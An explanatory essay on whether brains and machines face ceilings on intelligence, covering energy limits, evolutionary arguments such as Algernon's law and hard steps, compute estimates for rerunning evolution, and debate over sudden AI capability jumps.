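Engineers might try to make the brain faster without making it bigger. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. Yudkowsky calls this the hundred-step rule. Billions of neurons can work in parallel, but this doesn't help with a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

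Smaller parts would shorten the distances signals travel, but they are less reliable. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels, tiny valves that let charged atoms through. Heat makes these valves open and close at random. A single accidental opening has no serious effect in an ordinary axon, but Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that in a much thinner one it would often start a false signal that travelled all the way along.

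The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer ion channels would cause fewer false signals because they would open by accident less often, but opening them to transmit a signal would take more energy. In the abstract of a 2014 talk, *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, Laughlin calls many of the constraints on the brain's energy efficiency inescapable.

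### How much further biology could go

The neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated that the human brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size. He extrapolated from how the cortex and its wiring change as brains get larger. Beyond that volume, the extra wiring would reduce capacity by more than the extra neurons increased it.

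Growing from 1,350 to 3,500 cubic centimetres would be about 1.4 doublings in brain volume, compared with 1.8 from chimpanzees to humans. If every doubling added the same amount of ability, a brain at Hofman's limit would exceed ours by about three quarters of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each extra cubic centimetre adds less as a brain approaches its peak. These estimates assume that the brain's design stays the same.

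The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding neurons very likely brings diminishing returns. Laughlin also expects diminishing returns and doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. Neither gives a figure for how much more intelligent a biological brain could be.

Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist in Bremen, says that the brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering sequences of events all have the same basic arrangement. If evolution has repeatedly produced the same design, that design may have little room for improvement.

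Heinrich Reichert, another biologist in the same article, instead attributes the similar circuits to evolution having to reuse parts that have existed for half a billion years, which he compares to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. The circuits could then be the best possible with neurons but far worse than what other components would allow. Roth's examples are also abilities that bees share with people, so they are weak evidence about abstract reasoning.

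Engineers are freer than evolution is to change a design that is nearing its physical limits. The article warned that transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, because a single stray boron atom would affect how they worked. Chip makers avoided much of this problem by changing the transistor's shape so that it needed fewer such atoms.

### Algernon's law

If a simple change could make people much more intelligent, evolution should already have made it. Yudkowsky (1996) states this as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a mouse becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines.

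The argument is that human brains grew a great deal in recent evolution, so simple mutations affecting intelligence must have been subject to selection as they arose. A mutation that greatly increased intelligence without serious drawbacks would have spread. Any simple mutation that could still greatly increase intelligence must therefore have drawbacks, at least for prehistoric foragers.

Yudkowsky imagined getting around this by stimulating part of a child's brain so that it took over neurons from other parts. The child might become extraordinary at one kind of thinking and worse at others. In the wild, as he put it, being the best chess player in the tribe would not make up for being eaten by a tiger. He never presented the law as absolute, and compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers should know even though things don't always go wrong.

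The law rules out less than it seems to. It depends on the useful mutations having already occurred, but in a breeding population of 10,000, a particular one could take millions of years to appear and spread. It also applies only to changes that are both simple and large. A thousand variants that each raise ability slightly could all be harmless and still be rare, because selection on each is so weak.

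### Three reasons evolution may have missed a better brain

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turn the same idea into a test. They ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer: trade-offs have changed since the trait evolved, people want something other than fitness, or evolution could not produce the design.

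The trade-offs that limited the size of the human brain have changed a great deal. Needing another 400 kilocalories a day could have killed an ancestor in a bad winter, but today a large sandwich supplies that much. Caesarean sections make large heads less dangerous at birth. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggest in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021) that it might now be worth making the brain grow somewhat more before birth or for slightly longer in infancy.

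The demands on people have changed as well. Foragers had to notice predators out of the corner of their eye, while office workers have to ignore distractions for hours. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Bostrom and colleagues think that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability to do mathematics and read, perhaps while weakening their sense of smell or their ability to find their way by landmarks.

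They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands, so the trade-off may not have changed.

Changing brain size would probably have a modest effect on intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, slightly higher than Yudkowsky's figure of 0.3. Even if size caused the whole correlation, a brain 120 cubic centimetres larger (one standard deviation) would add only about 5 or 6 IQ points.

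Contraception is the clearest example of the difference between human goals and fitness, because people value it and selection would never favour it. Human goals and fitness also differ when it comes to intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. Yudkowsky's 1996 page gives boredom and exhaustion as an example. A person who could work on one problem for years without tiring might make great discoveries, but in prehistory would probably have had fewer children than someone who gave up and went to find food, so selection would not have favoured removing the limit.

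Evolution could not produce some designs, such as an animal that grows silicon chips to help its neurons calculate. It also gets stuck when every small change to a design makes it worse. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the human appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually remove it. Evolution can also be too slow, since a mutation with a small advantage may take hundreds of thousands of years to spread.

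These answers make some improvements to people plausible, and they weaken the case for a general ceiling even more, because engineers building a computer face none of these restrictions.

### What the most able people show

Some people do much better than average with a brain of similar size and energy supply, so the average brain isn't close to the limit for either. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person, apparently with a brain less than twice the average size. Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, a little less than average for a man, though he was 76 when he died and brains shrink with age. The novelist Anatole France's brain weighed about 1,000 grams, and Ivan Turgenev's about 2,000.

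The correlation between brain size and ability fits these cases. If it is 0.3 to 0.4, we would expect someone 4 standard deviations above average in ability to have a brain only 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations larger than average. That is 140 to 190 cubic centimetres, or 11 to 14 percent.

Connections between brain areas may matter more. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with higher IQs tended to have more direct routes between brain areas. The same year, a team that included the neuroscientist Edward Bullmore tested working memory in 29 people, and those whose brain areas communicated fastest and most directly did best. Bullmore concluded that an intelligent brain can't simply use as little wiring as possible. The second study was small, and neither study shows what causes the differences.

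According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, the most able people use less energy to think. Richard Haier and colleagues supported this idea with brain scans in 1988. *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009), a review of the research, reports that most early studies agreed, but later ones gave contradictory results that depended on sex, the type of task and its difficulty. The hypothesis is therefore unproven, but the research gives no reason to think that brilliant people need much more energy to think.

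Human variation is therefore good evidence that the average person is below the ceiling for a brain of that size, but it doesn't show how far the ceiling is above the most intelligent people. Perhaps von Neumann was close to it, and everyone else has more harmful mutations or had worse luck as a child.

### Hsu's calculation

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, argued in 2014 that biology could produce far greater intelligence than von Neumann's. He estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and asked what would happen if someone had the better version of each.

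Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally, and whether a person has the better version of each is an independent coin toss. The average person then has 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 is 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. In general, someone with the better version of all *n* variants is √*n* standard deviations above average.

Hsu translated this into an IQ of more than 1,000. He doubted that IQ scores mean anything at that level, but was confident that such a person would be far more able than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 100 billion people would be only about 6.7 standard deviations above average.

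The figure of 100 standard deviations counts only genetic differences. If half of the variation in ability is genetic, 100 genetic standard deviations equal about 71 standard deviations of actual ability. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the genetic effects add together.

Hsu argues that the effects of gene variants can be added up because most of the genetic variation in traits like intelligence seems to be additive, and because breeders have changed such traits greatly. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and in about a hundred generations raised the kernels' oil content from about 5 percent to about 20 percent. At eight weeks old, meat chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as chickens from 1957 raised on the same feed.

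But an additive pattern among living people is weak evidence about someone 71 standard deviations above them, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. Height is also largely additive, but a man 100 standard deviations taller than average would be almost 9 metres tall. At five times the average height, he would weigh 125 times as much as an average man, but his bones would have only 25 times the cross-sectional area, so each square centimetre of bone would have to carry five times the load. Brains have similar limits on energy and wiring.

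Some variants may also have drawbacks. Fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and hearts, and some variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with autism. Two variants that each raise intelligence might do so in the same way, so that having both is no better than having one.

Hsu's conclusion can hold despite most of these problems, because it requires only a small part of the calculated gain. Even a tenth of the 71 standard deviations, about 7, would put someone slightly above the most able person who has ever lived. A human brain with ordinary neurons could probably be somewhat better than von Neumann's. Whether the improvement could be as large as the gap between chimpanzees and people is unknown, because nobody knows where the effects stop adding up.

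### Heat per operation

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing requires. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature, the minimum is about 0.003 attojoules. (An attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule.)

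In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about 15,000 attojoules for each synaptic operation, in which a signal passes from one neuron to another. That is more than a million times the physical minimum (about 5 million times by these figures). He concluded that physics would allow a brain of the same size and temperature to think a million times as fast. In 2021, Levy and Calvert estimated an even larger gap, with neurons using about 100 million times the lowest possible energy for their computations.

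In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argues that Landauer's minimum is the wrong comparison because it applies only if the computer works infinitely slowly or is wrong half the time. A reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (0.16 attojoules), roughly 50 times the minimum.

Cannell also argues that a synapse handles more than one bit, because it multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection, and the result can take many values. If a synapse represents these values by the number of charged particles that cross it, random variation in that number limits precision, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. He estimates that 8 bits take about 100,000 particles. Even at 0.1 electronvolts per particle, which is low and unreliable, the total is 1,600 attojoules.

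The brain's 15,000 attojoules can therefore look extremely wasteful or nearly optimal.

| What one synaptic operation has to do | Minimum energy (attojoules) | Brain's use compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit, at Landauer's limit | 0.003 | 5 million times |
| Erase one bit reliably | 0.16 | 90,000 times |
| Multiply with 5-bit precision, using about 1,000 particles | 16 | 900 times |
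| Multiply with 8-bit precision, using about 100,000 particles | 1,600 | 9 times |

Much of the disagreement is about which row to use. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because AI research suggests that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. He acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than this, and cites measurements of about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so accounting for the less precise ones lowers the average energy per synapse much less than it lowers the energy of a typical synapse.

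Cannell's other main argument is about wiring. He estimates that sending one bit reliably along a wire takes at least 1 electronvolt per nanometre. Across all the brain's wiring, that comes to about 1 watt, not far below what he thinks the brain uses for signalling. He concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the practical limit for its size.

Critics on LessWrong object that the figure for energy per nanometre describes wires made from ordinary materials and is not a law of physics. Light, for example, can carry a signal a long way with very little loss. Cannell agrees that light is far better over long distances, but says its wavelength makes optical parts too large for the short connections that fill most of a brain or chip. He also sets aside superconductors, which carry current without resistance, and doesn't consider reversible computers, which could in principle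 use less energy than Landauer's limit by not erasing bits.

Yudkowsky compares the brain with what physics allows, while Cannell compares it with what a similar machine could do using foreseeable technology, so both could be roughly right. Cannell's comparison is more useful for predicting the next few decades of hardware, and Yudkowsky's for asking what is possible at all.

Neither measures intelligence. Cannell's essay leaves out what he calls software efficiency, or how good the brain's learned methods are, and this is where people most obviously fall short. Yudkowsky notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A solar-powered pocket calculator does it instantly on less than a thousandth of a watt, while the brain uses 20 watts. Each synapse may use its energy well, but the brain as a whole is badly organised for arithmetic.

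### A machine with more watts

A machine could use more power than the 20 watts that would limit even a perfectly efficient brain. Cannell calculates that a computer with the brain's structure and efficiency would use about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times as fast. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand hours of thinking would cost a dollar. Running a million times as fast as the brain would take about 10 megawatts, and a 1-gigawatt power station produces as much power as 50 million brains use.

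Cooling is harder. By Cannell's figures, a machine using ten megawatts in the space of a human head would be hotter than the surface of the sun, so engineers would have to spread it out. Signals would then take longer to cross it, though they could travel about a million times as fast as the fastest signals in the brain.

Today's chips are also much less suitable than the machine he imagines. He estimates that a 2021 graphics processor could calculate about as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand of them could hold one brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it at once, but each copy would use far more energy than a brain because the chips constantly move data in and out of memory.

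Cannell concludes that the speed of progress after engineers match the brain depends on how efficient the brain is. If practical hardware could be a million times more efficient than the brain, engineers who matched the brain could expect perhaps two more decades of hardware improvement at the usual pace, or the same gains much sooner if AI sped up the work. If the brain is already efficient, they will have made most of those gains by the time they match it, and further progress will have to come from better software or from larger machines that use more power.

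## What evolution can say about the difficulty of building AI

Natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding brains or trying to build one. Engineers can plan ahead, so it seems they should be able to do the same and then go further. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared them to people who wanted to fly and could see from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible.

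Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that humans can build AI because evolution produced human intelligence. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely difficult, and engineers can solve it using whatever method they like. In the second, engineers copy evolution by simulating it on fast computers. Both versions assume that evolution didn't succeed through extraordinary luck.

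### An upper limit on the difficulty

Yudkowsky argues that any level of intelligence should be easier for engineers to reach than it was for natural selection. Engineers can hold a whole design in mind and correct it before they build anything, while selection may need hundreds of generations to spread one helpful mutation. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization.

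Evolution has also solved problems that human engineers have not. For example, nobody has built a machine that gathers its own materials and copies itself as a bacterium does. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had an enormous head start, so his rule is about how much work a problem takes, not who solves it first.

Even so, this upper limit on the difficulty is loose. If selection took 500 million years to get from early brains to ours, engineers could take 50 years or 50,000 and still be far faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in the engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The limit also applies only up to the human level, because evolution on Earth never produced anything smarter than humans.

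### From *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*

Yudkowsky also argues from how long each step took evolution. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than 2 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. In the same proportions, the engineers' last step would take a few months.

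He doesn't claim that the proportions have to match. Everything up to *Homo erectus* might be much easier for engineers than it was for selection, and the rest only slightly easier. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because no observations give us reason to expect such an irregular pattern.

A bigger difficulty is that AI hasn't gained abilities in the order hominids did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could have crossed a forest and picked fruit. Language models learned to write essays and solve mathematics problems without first learning to forage. Their abilities are so uneven that there may be no moment at which AI is "at the level of *Homo erectus*", and so no point from which to measure the short last step. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2013, writing that if the second 90 years proved necessary, he would conclude that engineers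 had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one.

The argument works better for a machine that learns as broadly as an ape does. Turning such a machine into human-level AI should take relatively little new design, so Shulman cautions that chimpanzee-level AI might give people little warning of human-level AI.

### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Bats and dolphins find their way by sonar. We can reasonably conclude that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. In his talk, Shulman contrasts sonar with intelligence, for which this reasoning fails. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering about the odds would live on a planet where it had. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can only be made where there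 are observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules by imagining that God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people discovers that their room number is 10 or lower and has to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

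Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who exists. A low room number is certain after heads but has only a 1 percent chance after tails, so the probability of heads given a low number is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing a low room number makes the two equally likely.

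The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would be far more observers like us if it evolved often. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts this rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. The rule also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain of it. The rule is hard to trust because it settles such questions with almost no regard to evidence about the world.

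If we use the self-sampling assumption and compare ourselves with other evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved gives us no evidence of how hard that was. We then have to look at the timing of events in Earth's history and at what other animals can do.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few hard steps. A hard step is a change that would take longer, on average, than the time a planet can support life, and most planets never complete even one.

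Hanson explained the consequences with a story about picking locks. In a simple version, a huge number of people each have one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first lock takes ten hours on average and the second takes a hundred. Only about one person in 2,000 opens both.

The few people who open both locks within the hour spend about 20 minutes on each, on average, and have about 20 minutes left over, even though the second lock is much harder. In any given minute, someone working on the first lock has about a 1 in 600 chance of opening it, and someone working on the second has about a 1 in 6,000 chance. These chances hardly depend on which minute it is, so taking 10 minutes over the first lock and 40 over the second is about as likely as the reverse. If the second lock normally took a million hours, far fewer people would succeed, but those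 who did would still have opened it in about 20 minutes on average.

The same holds for any number of hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time at which a planet that completes all *n* steps reaches step number *m*:

average time of step *m* = *mT*/(*n* + 1)

Here *T* is how long the planet can support life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through that period. This timing best fits four hard steps, since the last of four should come at 4/5 of *T*.

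The chance that all *n* steps finish this early, on a planet that completes them, is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is 21 percent for seven steps and about one in 3 billion for a hundred. So luck may explain why evolution got through a few bottlenecks quickly, but it can't explain the same speed across hundreds of separate improvements to the brain. Carter first thought there were only one or two hard steps, because he assumed Earth would stay habitable for as long as the sun kept shining steadily. He revisited the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after other researchers had estimated a much shorter future for life on Earth.

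### Whether the human step was a hard one

Hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, but our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived only about 6 million years ago. Suppose that human intelligence was the last of five hard steps, and that the first four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that the last step came within *t* billion years of the fourth is 1 − (1 − *t*/4.5)⁴.

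| When the wait for human intelligence began | Length of the wait (years) | Chance of a wait that short |
|---|---|---|
| At the split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 0.5% |
| With ancestors at the level of a mouse | 50 million | 4% |
| With the early animals | 500 million | 38% |

Yudkowsky concludes that evolution had no hidden difficulty in getting from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans. He thinks a hard step between mice and humans is improbable but not quite impossible. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious, saying only that the last 6 million years contain at most one hard step.

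The difference matters because we don't know when the wait began. If only an ape like our common ancestor with chimpanzees could have taken the step, the wait was 6 million years and a hard step is very unlikely. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. In that case the wait may have begun with the first animals, and a hard step is quite plausible. The wait's recent end wouldn't be surprising either, since a species is likely to ask where it came from soon after it becomes able to.

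Even if there was a hard step here, it need not have been a difficult piece of brain design. Watson describes it as the combination of characteristics that separates humans from their close relatives. It may have been rare for an animal to have a large brain, free hands and a social life in which language was useful, all at once. Engineers don't have to wait for such a coincidence. The close similarity between human and chimpanzee brains also makes it less likely that the human brain was a wholly new design.

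### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat such animals as better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large brains and use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the other great apes in their tool use and sense of number.

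Complex learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved several times from very simple beginnings. This makes a hard step between the first nervous systems and clever animals unlikely, unless these species share some hidden advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many groups of animals, but all of them use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. The wormlike ancestor may similarly have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to enlarge.

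Land animals may also have benefited from some of the same luck as humans. Crows, elephants and humans all evolved their present abilities after an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and the extinction may have made room for larger brains in all three lines. Octopuses are harder to explain this way because they lived in the sea.

None of these animals reached the human level. This leaves Shulman with three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once nervous systems exist, there is a hard step between the intelligence of crows and that of humans, or the common ancestor had a rare kind of brain that was easy to extend. The lack of rivals today doesn't settle which is right, because the first technological species may take over the niche and prevent others from evolving, as modern humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

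Even if our ancestors' brains were a rare product of evolution, AI need not be hard to build. Yudkowsky imagines an evolutionary step so hard that most clusters of galaxies contain no mice. Engineers might still find that step easy, because they can plan ahead, and if they got stuck they could study actual mice. If the step were hard for engineers too, he expected AI researchers to spend decades able to match a lizard but not a mouse. AI has not visibly stalled in this way since 2013, although modern systems are hard to compare with animals.

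### An Earth without hard steps

Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Their 2025 journal article, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, collects eight published lists of candidates. The five most common are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. All eight lists include humans. The five steps came about 840 million years apart on average, which fits the idea of even spacing.

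The main reason to think these events were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and his co-authors suggest other explanations, including that some innovations may have evolved several times in groups that later died out. Plants inherited their photosynthetic machinery from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in different photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably not know they had existed.

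The first success can also prevent a second one by using up the food or space that a newcomer would need. The delays may have an environmental cause too. Large animals need oxygen, which took billions of years to build up in the atmosphere, so humans may have appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier.

Mills and his co-authors don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, though, much of the time evolution took was needed for the planet to change, for example to develop an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Computers don't need such changes to learn, so the evolutionary inference becomes stronger.

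Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but still thinks there were hard steps. Adding 1.5 billion years of delays to the model lowers the best estimate from four steps to between two and three, and he counts the arrival of humans as one of those steps. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly find no other planet with an atmosphere like ours, whereas if there are no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets where life has had enough time. Oxygen together with methane would be especially good evidence of life, because oxygen can also form without it.

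### The cost of rerunning evolution

The second version of the inference requires computers that can do as much searching as evolution did. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of activity in all animals' neurons within one year. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ in total, and multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. The required speed depends on how detailed the simulation has to be.

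| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for all of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating groups of neurons together | about 1 | 10³⁴ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic | about 1 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Most detailed | about 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their own inputs give a lower end of about 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so even another century at that rate would make them only about 10¹⁵ times as powerful.

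Engineers could use far less computation than a full simulation of evolution would need by leaving out its waste. Much of natural selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. A programmer could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but had no way to tell which. If our own evolution depended on extreme luck, engineers might need more computation, because they might have to simulate many planets to succeed on one.

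Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons. Her estimate, which she called the evolution anchor, assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any given time over roughly a billion years, and that the average one had a brain about as powerful as a roundworm's. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations, close to what the least demanding simulation in the table would use in its year-long run. Cotra gave this estimate only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast, and most of her other estimates were far lower.

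Computers are still nowhere near these figures. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in late 2024, was about 170 times as fast as the leading machine when the 2012 estimate was made, roughly the rate of progress Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The research group Epoch AI put one of the largest AI training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Cotra's figure is some 200 trillion times larger. Yet by then developers had trained systems that could write software and solve competition-level mathematics problems. They used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust all of a network's connections at once, whereas evolution relies on random changes whose effects take time to appear. The computation evolution used is therefore at best a very high upper limit. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that it is a poor guide to what engineers need, because they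 use computation so differently.

### What evolution throws away

Pope thinks the difference in method also undermines predictions that AI will improve suddenly. He was responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities jump in many domains at once while the methods for keeping it under control stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew very quickly after evolution had improved brains slowly for millions of years.

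Pope's explanation is that brains learn faster than genes evolve, but nearly all of what animals learned was lost when they died. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

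This calculation is very crude because it treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to a generation of selection, which can shift thousands of genes across a population. But the exact ratio matters little to his argument, because learning within a lifetime is clearly much faster than genetic change.

AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computation into training one large network, which keeps what it learns from each step to the next. To waste learning as evolution did, they would have to let millions of small networks learn for billions of steps each, delete them all, slightly change the design and start again. Researchers have tried milder versions of learning at two levels. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer level, and later work got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner-level computation.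 Pope concludes that AI has no billionfold waste of learning that a single change could suddenly put to use.

He admits that developers usually train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing all the earlier training would make only a modest difference.

Pope's argument against comparing evolution directly with AI training is strong, but its weak point is the assumption that culture explains the whole jump in human abilities. In his view, the abilities of individual brains improved smoothly and mattered little until culture could accumulate. If improvements in the brain made people much better at using culture, as Yudkowsky thinks, then changes to an AI's design might also have disproportionately large effects.

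Pope also accepts that AI could improve very quickly by other routes, either by helping with AI research or by seeking out new data that teaches it useful skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. In a response published later in 2023, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that these routes are much like the feedback that worries people who use the analogy. Pope himself says that they resemble culture, because the output of one generation becomes training material for the next.

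The sudden improvement in humans suggests a similar jump in AI only if AI would undergo a comparable change of mechanism. Someone who predicts such a jump has to explain what would change in how AI systems learn and why it would make such a large difference.

AI research done by AIs is one candidate, since brains never redesigned themselves during evolution. Another is retaining what AI systems learn but currently lose. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but it normally forgets the task afterwards unless someone saves the record or trains the model on it. If thousands of copies could reliably combine what they learned each day, progress might speed up as it did when people began to teach each other. The size of the speedup would depend on how much useful learning is being lost now, which researchers can measure in AI systems without evidence about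 hominids.

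## How far AI could surpass humans

Humans could be close to the threshold for civilization and still be about as intelligent as anything can get. The timing argument is about the minimum intelligence civilization requires, and on its own it implies nothing about the maximum possible. To conclude that machines could far exceed people, we need another premise about how far the maximum is above the minimum.

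How far a technology can improve beyond the minimum needed to work varies a lot. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had an airspeed of about 50 kilometres an hour, not much more than it needed to stay up. By 1976 a jet had flown at more than 3,500 kilometres an hour, about 70 times as fast. In 1893 Henri Desgrange set the first official record for the distance cycled in an hour, a little over 35 kilometres. In 2022 Filippo Ganna rode almost 57, only 1.6 times as far. Aircraft improved more because they got much better engines, while bicycles in these records were still powered by the rider's legs. Someone who knew only how the first aeroplanes and bicycles performed couldn't have predicted either result.

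Technically Exists argues that the minimum intelligence needed for civilization is unlikely to also be the maximum that physics permits. This is reasonable if the two have different causes, since it would then be a coincidence if they were equal. The minimum depends on how hard it is to farm, write and make tools, while the maximum depends on physics and on how much there is to gain from thinking better. But a single cause could fix both, as Deutsch's universality would for understanding. Even without such a cause, the argument shows only that there is probably some room above the minimum, which could be small.

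### Speed, size, copies and quality

Most of the advantages a machine could have over humans don't depend on the threshold claim. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three of them: thinking faster, working as a large group, and thinking better.

A program that thought exactly like a person but a thousand times as fast would do 40 years of thinking in about two weeks, and it would make all of that person's mistakes. Speed helps most with problems that a mind could already solve with more time. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would have a human insight.

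Training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the computers that trained a model can run many copies at once. Epoch AI estimated that one 2025 training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the run lasted 100 days, the computers performed about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same computers could run almost 600,000 copies, provided they had enough memory.

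A crowd of copies is less useful than a crowd of different people, though, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three people each answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 90 percent of the time, while three copies that always agree are right only 80 percent of the time. Developers could reduce this problem by giving copies different training, and copies could then pass new skills to each other directly.

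A larger machine can hold more information and do more calculations at once. This could make it better at thinking or just let it do more of the same kind of thinking, depending on how much ability improves with size.

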